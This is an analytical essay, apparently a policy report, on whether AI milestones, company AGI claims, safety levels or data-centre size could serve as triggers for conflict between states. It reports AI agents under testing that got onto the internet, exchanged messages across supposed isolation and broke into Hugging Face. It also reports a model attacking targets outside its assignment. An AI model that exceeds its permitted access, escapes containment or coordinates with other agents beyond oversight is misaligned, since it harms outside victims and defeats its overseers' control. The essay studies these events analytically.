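### Why a company might speak or keep quiet

Investors generally reward a company for sounding close to AGI. Kagi News reported that OpenAI made its September claim while preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company also risks lawsuits over false statements. American courts seldom punish vague optimism, which they call puffery, so the company's lawyers would prefer "the AGI era" to a claim that outsiders could test.

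Under their earlier contracts, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. If Microsoft had accepted a declaration, that would have given a foreign government some evidence, because Microsoft would have lost money by accepting it. The expert panel might also have provided such evidence if it had been independent in practice. The April 2026 agreement removed OpenAI's contractual reason to exaggerate, but it also removed Microsoft's reason to dispute a declaration.

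Regulation and security concerns discourage companies from declaring AGI. A company that claims to have a decisive technology risks having its own government inspect it, restrict its exports or take it over. The claim also gives foreign spies and saboteurs a reason to focus on the company's staff and computers. If the technology really were decisive, officials might order the company to keep quiet. Companies are therefore especially unlikely to announce the advances that a rival government would most need to know about.

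A company's declaration of AGI may be weak evidence that it has AGI. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a foreign company has AGI. It also thinks the company is equally likely to be candid, announcing AGI only if it has it, or promotional, announcing it with every big launch. A company with AGI would always announce it, while one without it would do so half the time. The announcement is therefore twice as likely if the company has AGI, which raises the government's estimate from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

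If the claim turns out to be false, the government knows that the company is promotional and would announce AGI whether or not it had it, so its next announcement is not evidence of AGI. Secrecy weakens the first announcement as evidence too. If a company with AGI would hide it half the time, the government would be just as likely to hear the claim whether or not it was true, and should keep its estimate of the probability that the company has AGI at 5 per cent.

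A government might still raise its estimate over the years because the technology was improving. It would rely on tests, spies and the behaviour of customers for that.

### How governments treated nuclear announcements

Outside evidence can help confirm a nuclear announcement. On 11 April 2006 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had used a chain of 164 centrifuges to enrich uranium to about 3.5 per cent, the level that power stations use. IAEA inspectors were already visiting the plant and took samples. Before the end of the month, the agency reported that the results tended to confirm Iran's claim.

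The Security Council had been pressing Iran to stop enriching before the announcement, so Ahmadinejad's speech sharpened an existing dispute. A year later he claimed that Iran could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and an Iranian official indicated that 3,000 centrifuges were in use. Inspectors found about 1,300, and the IAEA's head said that Iran was still at an early stage. Other governments could check these claims against the inspectors' count instead of simply believing or ignoring them.

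North Korea had no inspectors when its foreign ministry announced on 10 February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons and was suspending its part in international talks. Its claim to have finished a bomb was far graver than Iran's. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, replied that the United States had assumed since the mid-1990s that North Korea could make nuclear weapons. South Korean officials questioned the claim. North Korea returned to the talks in July and promised in September to give up its weapons. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test of October 2006, and did so within a week.

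Other governments treated North Korea's declaration partly as a bid for better terms, and its test as a fact. A company's announcement that it has AGI is more like the declaration. Outsiders can test a model once the company releases it, as ARC Prize did with Astra on launch day, but their results measure performance on the tests they chose and don't settle what counts as AGI. They can't test a model that the company keeps to itself. METR's weeks inside Anthropic show that outsiders can examine some internal claims, but the company has to invite them in, and other governments have to trust them.

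Another difference is that Ahmadinejad and the North Korean foreign ministry spoke for their states, while Altman does not speak for the United States. The US government might know no more than foreign governments do about whether he is right.

### Attention without accuracy

A declaration could still become a focal point. Like Grand Central Station in Schelling's example, it would need common attention but no special merit, and it wouldn't even have to be accurate. It would have a date and a speaker, and newspapers everywhere would carry it. American officials would know that Chinese officials had heard it, and the Chinese would know that they knew. A secret intelligence report could be far better evidence without creating this common knowledge, because nobody could be sure who else had seen it.

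A declaration would also give a government that already wanted to attack a reason its officials could agree on, as Iraqi weapons of mass destruction did for the Bush administration. The attacker could tell its public and its allies that the Americans had admitted to having AGI, which would be easier to present than an estimate of the company's capabilities. Denials would not help much, because a country hiding a decisive weapon would also deny having it.

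False boasts have provoked rival governments before. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had only a handful. Americans believed him partly because Sputnik had shown in 1957 that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". The United States did not attack, but it built a much larger missile force and kept expanding it after satellite photographs showed that it was well ahead.

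The military scholar Zweibelson (2026) opens *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, with a fictional history in which OpenAI announces preliminary AGI in late 2026 and backs the claim with clear scientific evidence. China announces its own in 2027, after theft and reverse engineering. The United States seizes control of its companies' systems, and three years of prosperity and war preparations follow. War comes on 27 May 2030, when the American AGI takes over the country's defences and the Chinese AGI concludes within twelve hours that it faces a near-certain threat.

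The story is an illustration, not evidence of what governments would do. But even in the story, the announcement leads to lawsuits, regulation and theft, and the war begins over control of weapons. Elsewhere, Zweibelson mentions a possible nuclear attack on an adversary that is about to achieve AGI or is declaring that it has. He also argues that a country may be vulnerable only just before it can exploit AGI. If so, an attacker that waited for a truthful declaration might have waited too long, as might one that waited for a nuclear test.

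An inaccurate declaration could still matter, as the focal-point argument holds, but the argument works only if one declaration stands out from the rest. People trying to meet in New York can pick Grand Central because there is only one. With AGI, governments would have to choose among the *Nature* article of February 2026, the Astra launch in September, Altman's speeches in November and December, and any later launch. Each new claim also makes the earlier ones look less like turning points. Because the people making these claims usually gain from being believed, governments can dismiss any one claim without embarrassment.

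No government appears to have publicly tied a military threat to a company's declaration of AGI. A company could avoid triggering such a threat by not calling its system AGI, while its engineers continued the same work. It could also trigger the threat by accident if an executive exaggerated in an interview. And punishing companies for announcing progress would discourage the openness that Kreps wants.

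A declaration would carry more weight if costly actions came with it. A company might withdraw its best model from sale and hand it to the military, or its government might confirm the claim and put troops around the laboratory. A foreign government would then react mainly to those actions. A declaration alone is more likely to matter in a crisis that began over something else, when leaders who had already decided to fight could cite it as justification.

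## Have headline results and incidents moved governments?

A test result or an accident can alarm governments without any company claiming to have AGI. Several such events have made headlines around the world since 2016, and they provide a rough natural test of whether an AI event can become a focal point. Such an event might get officials' attention, change their policies or make them more willing to use force, and the first two can happen without the third. Officials can also discuss force in secret, as the Kennedy administration did over China's nuclear program, so the absence of public threats is only weak evidence that nobody considered it.

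### AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Many experts had expected people to keep winning against programs for another decade. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. The moves were public, so any strong player could judge the results without having to trust Google.

Chinese authorities forbade live coverage of AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, even in text. De Seta, who studies digital media in China, thinks they were probably worried about national pride. The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that, less than two months after the match, the central government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. An article republished by the think tank CNAS (2017) calls AlphaGo a second "Sputnik moment". It cites two professors, both advisers to the Chinese government, who told the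 *New York Times* that the games had galvanised politicians. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) gives a similar account, and the "war" in its headline refers to a set of research targets.

The story probably gives AlphaGo too much credit. Officials from across China's bureaucracy drafted the plan, which would have been hard to do in two months, and the government had already named AI as a priority in 2015, before either match. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, traces the plan's origins, and Creemers describes it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* summarises another of their readings, that the plan was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the officials who wrote it. Perhaps AlphaGo mainly helped officials who already wanted a national plan persuade others. That would be a real but modest effect on policy,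 and neither Beijing nor Washington treated the matches as a reason to threaten anyone.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

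DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computers could run it and repeat the tests. The cost of developing R1 was much harder to check. The widely quoted figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. Outsiders therefore could not confirm how cheaply China could catch up, which mattered more for the balance of power than what R1 could do.

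American agencies and several states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April 2025 the federal government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it relented in July. American chip controls dated from 2022, so R1 may have added urgency to an existing policy. Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders in February, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

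DeepSeek's R1 was a sign that the American lead in AI was shrinking. That made it a mild version of a threat to a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely cause of preventive war. Washington responded with trade rules and bans on DeepSeek's app. Bombing DeepSeek would not have eliminated R1, because people around the world had already downloaded it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

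On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to about 40 technology companies instead of releasing it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser".

The British government checked some of this itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

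Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. However, its performance was still improving when it reached the test's limit on computing, so an attacker who could afford more computing might get more out of it.

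The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but even people who had tested Mythos could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

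American officials reacted at once. *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks that same Tuesday, though most of them were already in the city for other meetings. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's interest partly to threats to the systems that banks use to send money. *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of definite urgency and said officials were having Anthropic delay a public release until they had worked everything out. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting with Canadian banks.

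The Federal Reserve relied on other people's evidence. It had no access to Mythos for at least three months after the meeting, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

The American government used its strongest measures against an American company, Anthropic. Zimmermann's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026) reports that the government temporarily blocked access to the company's Mythos model. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick released it to companies and agencies after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump changed his mind about the company that month and said it had "behaved very responsibly". Anthropic had already clashed with the Department of War before it announced Mythos, so fear of the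 model explains only part of the government's actions.

In China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, few commentators loudly doubted the company's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes the mood in the technology press as close to grudging respect. Officials were more worried. In August The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi’s visit* relayed a Bloomberg report that they thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic had refused China access. They were drawing up possible countermeasures, including sanctions and trade restrictions on American AI companies, but had no immediate plans to use them. They had in mind a response to American action against Chinese AI companies, and had not tied the countermeasures to any capability that Mythos or its successors might gain.

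China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September article as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The first of six AI risks Chen listed was that rumours and hostile propaganda could threaten China's political system. By November the foreign ministry was rejecting British warnings about Chinese AI hacking and calling for rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*.

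Mythos is the best candidate so far for an AI focal point, because officials in several governments, both rivals and allies, worried about the same model. It also changed policy, at least in Washington. But these officials were worried about hacking, which governments already have defences against and established ways to retaliate for. No official is known to have suggested attacking Anthropic or its computers.

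### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they got onto the internet and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to carry out the attack. They did this to complete their test, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outsiders learned far more about this event than they usually do about an AI company's claims, but it took them six weeks.

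In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but had reportedly started before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. OpenAI did more than either government, pausing some of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Xi Jinping gave a major speech on AI the day after OpenAI's disclosure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, presents the two events together as signs of a new age of cyber strategy, but such a speech takes time to prepare, so it was probably not a response to the disclosure.

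Many people would have said beforehand that an event like this was a line AI must not cross, yet it caused no international crisis. One likely reason is that both companies were American. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the US government had ordered the attack.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI described its Critical level before any of its models reached it. The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

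On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it, limiting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The UK AI Security Institute later tested Astra with OpenAI's safety filters switched off. TNW reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is independent evidence that Astra was more dangerous than the older model, but not that it met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

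The designation seems to have had little political effect of its own. The press was soon writing about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and "the AGI era" instead. Chen's article, reported two weeks after the designation, named only the older models, though he may have written it before the designation. At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on outside audits with six technology companies and vowed never to "stifle" AI. By then the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI, but so much else had happened that summer that nobody can say how much Astra contributed.

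### Why company safety levels are not red lines

A level like Critical has a name, a published definition and a date on which a model reached it, which are some of the things a red line needs. But a company uses its levels mainly to decide which safeguards to add. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical only until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met its own standard for that level. No government had said what it would do if OpenAI reached Critical.

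The company also judges its own models, largely on private evidence, and may assign a level as a precaution. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This is sensible for safety, but a foreign government could not tell from the announcement whether the model had reached that level or OpenAI was only unsure.

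Other companies set different thresholds. Google DeepMind calls every threshold in its framework a "critical capability level", so "critical" is less alarming there than at OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic's policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for it. A rival that treated OpenAI's Critical level as its red line would therefore have had no equivalent for Anthropic, which went on to build Mythos.

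Companies can also change their own safety rules. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a government cannot base a threat of war on a definition that a foreign company may rewrite.

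### Officials in simulated crises

None of these events persuaded a government that its rival was about to build AGI. RAND runs a series of exercises, "Day After AGI", to explore how officials might respond if that happened. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing advisers to the American president in a crisis that changes halfway through.

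*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for government support.

The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage gave more weight to options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. How the participants defined AGI affected how much time they thought they had, and therefore how urgently they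 advised acting. RAND's main findings do not include a recommendation to attack China's programme.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants did discuss war. The scenario begins after a huge cyberattack on the United States has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war and require an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. After a week of game time, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own, and they wanted to work with China. OpenAI took about as long to identify its agents in the real attack on Hugging Face. Participants in the exercise considered war because of the deaths and a suspected culprit, not because of China's progress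 in AI.

European officials have asked for clearer thresholds after similar exercises. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France through a simulated crisis in which criminals exploit an AI model that the government had backed. Without an agreed trigger for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They wanted thresholds for emergency management, which need only one government's agreement, so their request is not evidence that they would use a threshold to justify a war.

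RAND's exercises are better evidence of which questions officials ask than of what they would do. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. RAND looked partly for people with an interest in AI, who may take a claim of AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. RAND's original "Day After" project, which explored nuclear proliferation after the Cold War, was likewise "fundamentally exploratory", but its scenarios began with a much clearer event, the use of nuclear weapons.

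All the participants in a RAND session are also on the same side, and China's actions are scripted. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, in which separate teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Playing against people who are trying to win may make players more willing to fight. Players also face no consequences for being wrong, whereas a real president would have to weigh the chance of nuclear retaliation.

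## Could a large computing cluster serve as the visible line?

Companies cannot easily hide the buildings where they train a model, even if they exaggerate what it can do or keep it secret. A government that distrusted announcements and test results could watch data centres instead. An AI data centre holds a computing cluster, which is a large group of specialised chips wired together, along with the equipment that powers and cools them.

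### The case for watching construction

The largest sites use as much electricity as cities. The city of San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. In September 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs in Tennessee, with enough power for about 946 MW of computing equipment. By November an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

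Such sites also take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total capacity. A rival could follow the work by satellite and estimate when the site would be finished. Unlike a nuclear test, a cluster would give early warning, because it has to exist before anyone can train a model on it.

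The size of a cluster is somewhat related to what its owner can build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. It also warns that an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Because anyone can buy satellite pictures, each government would know that the other had seen the same buildings.

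Some American analysts already discuss data centres as targets. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the study as suggesting strikes on those facilities. But CNAS also warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case the clusters might be the only sign a government had.

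### How outsiders measure a data centre

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through company announcements, news reports and satellite pictures. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Low-resolution pictures, available about every three days, show when workers clear the land and put up roofs. Sharper pictures show how many fans each cooling unit has.

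The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the number and size of the fans, analysts can estimate how much heat each unit removes, and then calculate

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the capacity available for the computing equipment alone, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

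Permits are the other main source, because American companies usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit shows how many there are and how powerful each is. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is less true of the largest sites. For the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources, including reported figures and its own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

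Analysts estimate computing capacity by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking. A 1,000 MW site full of 1,200-watt chips would hold about 480,000 of them. Epoch then converts the total to an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, to compare sites with different hardware. When it doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner has been buying.

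These estimates are good enough for following an industry but too rough for a precise red line. Epoch estimates that about 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On that basis, New Carlisle could have between about 740 and 1,450 MW, and Colossus 2 between about 680 and 1,320 MW. A government that drew its line at 1,000 MW could not be confident that either site had crossed it. According to *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article, Epoch expected New Carlisle to reach 1,000 MW before any other site, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch's first estimate for Fairwater was an impossible 1,500 MW because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

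Which cluster is the largest depends on the measure. New Carlisle has more electrical power, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* treats Colossus 2 as the world's largest because of its computing capacity.

Epoch's database is missing many sites. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can steal documents, but a government that relied on them would again have to ask its allies to trust secret evidence. The public evidence is also hard to reproduce in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch does not explain in detail how to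 interpret the pictures, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it.

### From a building to a capability

Even a government that knew a site's exact capacity would not know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can run experiments, train a new model or answer customers' questions.

A government might not know whose models a cluster is running. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Companies and journalists disclosed these arrangements, but many others are secret. A government that bombed a site to stop one company might hit a different company instead.

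A company's algorithms are also invisible from above. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and a 2024 study involving Epoch estimated that the amount needed for language models falls to about a third each year. The table shows how much training compute would later be needed for a result that now takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The last row assumes the same chips and training time.

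| | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Site needed after two years, if it takes 900 MW now | 100 MW | 25 MW |

Epoch tries to track sites in the United States only down to about 100 MW. A 25 MW site would be about the size of an ordinary corporate data centre, which can need 20 MW or more, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A line based on size therefore becomes easier to evade every year, and better chips would make evasion easier still.

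The same arithmetic limits how much a rival's small clusters should reassure a government. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. If efficiency improves threefold each year and Chinese engineers have the new methods too, Huawei's site could match Colossus 2's present capability in less than two and a half years. At sixfold, it would take about eighteen months. By then Colossus 2 or its successors would be able to do much more.

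A company can also divide its computing among several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centres. By early June 2026, according to Epoch, thirteen Google sites had a combined capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, but none had more than about 310,000. The largest single site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, had 760,000. A government that looked only for the largest site would have found Prometheus and missed Google's sites, which together had more than twice as much capacity.

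Some stages of training are easier to divide among distant buildings than others. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, the chips have to exchange information constantly. Afterwards, developers let the model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Much of this second stage is generating separate attempts, which chips in different buildings can do without constant contact. From outside, this work would look much like serving customers. Developers now devote a growing share of their computing to this stage and to letting finished models reason for longer before they answer.

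GPT-5 is an example of how this can break the link between size and progress. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra training after pretraining than from building a bigger model. Epoch expected this to be temporary, since developers would soon need larger clusters for the later stage too. But a rival that judged the two models by training compute would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable. The correlation that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite is strong partly because it covers models whose training compute differed by enormous factors, so it is much less useful for comparing two recent models.

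Large clusters will probably still matter to whoever builds AGI first. A company that learns to train more efficiently usually uses the saving to train a stronger model, and a country that wanted to run millions of copies of an AGI would need enough chips. Having few large clusters is therefore some evidence that a country is not in the lead. The opposite inference is much weaker, because several American companies have enormous clusters and none has demonstrated a decisive military advantage.

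The record for size changes too often to stand out. Between September 2024 and May 2026, new or expanded sites broke the record for computing capacity eight times, and the record doubled about every seven months. A round number such as 1,000 MW might be more memorable, but the New Carlisle site has apparently passed it without any government treating that as a crisis.

### Compute thresholds in law

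The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

California's 2025 law sets a higher figure, 10²⁶, and counts compute used for later training as well as pretraining. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute figure.

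Regulators use the figures to decide which models to examine more closely. Under the European law, a developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not pose the risks the law covers, and the Commission can designate a model that does pose them even if it falls below that figure. The Commission can also change the figure. This flexibility makes sense for regulation, but it would weaken a red line, just as companies' freedom to rewrite their safety levels does.

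Neither figure was meant to mark AGI. Epoch has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is above the European threshold, but GPT-4 was far from AGI under the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and others.

A satellite also cannot show when a company exceeds these figures. A training run using 30 per cent of Prometheus's May 2026 peak speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁶ in about two and a half days. Regulators depend on developers to count the operations and report them.

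The United States had a reporting threshold for computing clusters from October 2023, when President Biden set it by executive order, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Owners had to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the 8-bit capacity of about 50,000 H100s. By August 2024, the largest site on Epoch's list had the equivalent of 80,000. A reporting rule still works when clusters pass its threshold this quickly, because the only result is more reports. If the threshold had been a red line for war, the government that set it would have had to attack or back down within ten months.

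Some proposed treaties would turn figures like these into limits that governments agree to follow and let others check. Without such an agreement, a compute threshold only determines when companies report to their own country's regulators.

### Opening day as a deadline

A cluster's completion could still serve as a deadline for attack, as the start-up of the Osirak reactor did. The comparison partly holds, since both kinds of building take years to finish and are visible from above. But forecasts of when a data centre will open are rough. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, and a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

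However, a data centre opens in stages, whereas a reactor starts up once. The New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, had computing capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips in June 2025, 470,000 that December and 690,000 by March 2026. Epoch projects 1.7 million for March 2028. If an attacker waited for the site to be finished, Anthropic could use much of it for years before the attack.

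Switching on a data centre also creates no radioactive hazard that would deter a later attack, whereas starting the Osirak reactor would have created one. The attacker may even gain by waiting for the chips to arrive. Epoch puts the cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per 1,000 MW of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks, so an attack on an empty building would destroy the cheaper part. Epoch normally allows 150 days between when the roof is finished and when operations start. An attacker that wanted to destroy the chips before anyone used them would have to strike late in that period.

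The end of a training run is the more important deadline, because the company can then copy the model's weights to other sites, and bombing the original cluster will not remove those copies. But outsiders cannot see when a run ends, which may be weeks or months after the building opens. In the meantime, the company can keep training smaller models elsewhere, as Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets implies. Epoch's database listed 86 sites in September 2026, and those held less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

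An attack on a working data centre would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AGI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency report that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training models to running them, but the Brookings paper adds that other researchers consider the trend unclear. If the shift is real, an attack would increasingly cut off hospitals, banks and ordinary users. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise this problem and suggest inspections that could separate dangerous projects from consumer services, but inspections would require the target's cooperation.

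A government could make its cluster look more threatening by building it on a military base and serving no customers from it. Such a cluster would differ in kind, in Schelling's sense, from a commercial one, and a rival could infer more about the government's intentions from that difference than from another few hundred megawatts. But a government that knew this could put its secret project inside a commercial data centre.

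### Why Iran attacked data centres in 2026

Governments have already attacked data centres in wartime, but apparently not to stop AI development. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia fired a cruise missile at a government data centre, according to Microsoft. The attack came before ChatGPT existed, and its obvious purpose was to disrupt the Ukrainian state.

The clearest recent case began on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the attack disrupted banks, payment companies and a delivery service. AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of one group of data centres, but the attack disabled two of the three groups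 in its Emirati region.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS would not comment, and an Air Force contractor said that sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, although less important military data might have been affected. The explanation from Iran's Fars News Agency, quoted in translation in TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*, concerned the sites' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" and did not mention AI. Two scholars at the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggest that Iran probably also wanted to punish American companies and the local organisations that relied on them, and to threaten further damage.

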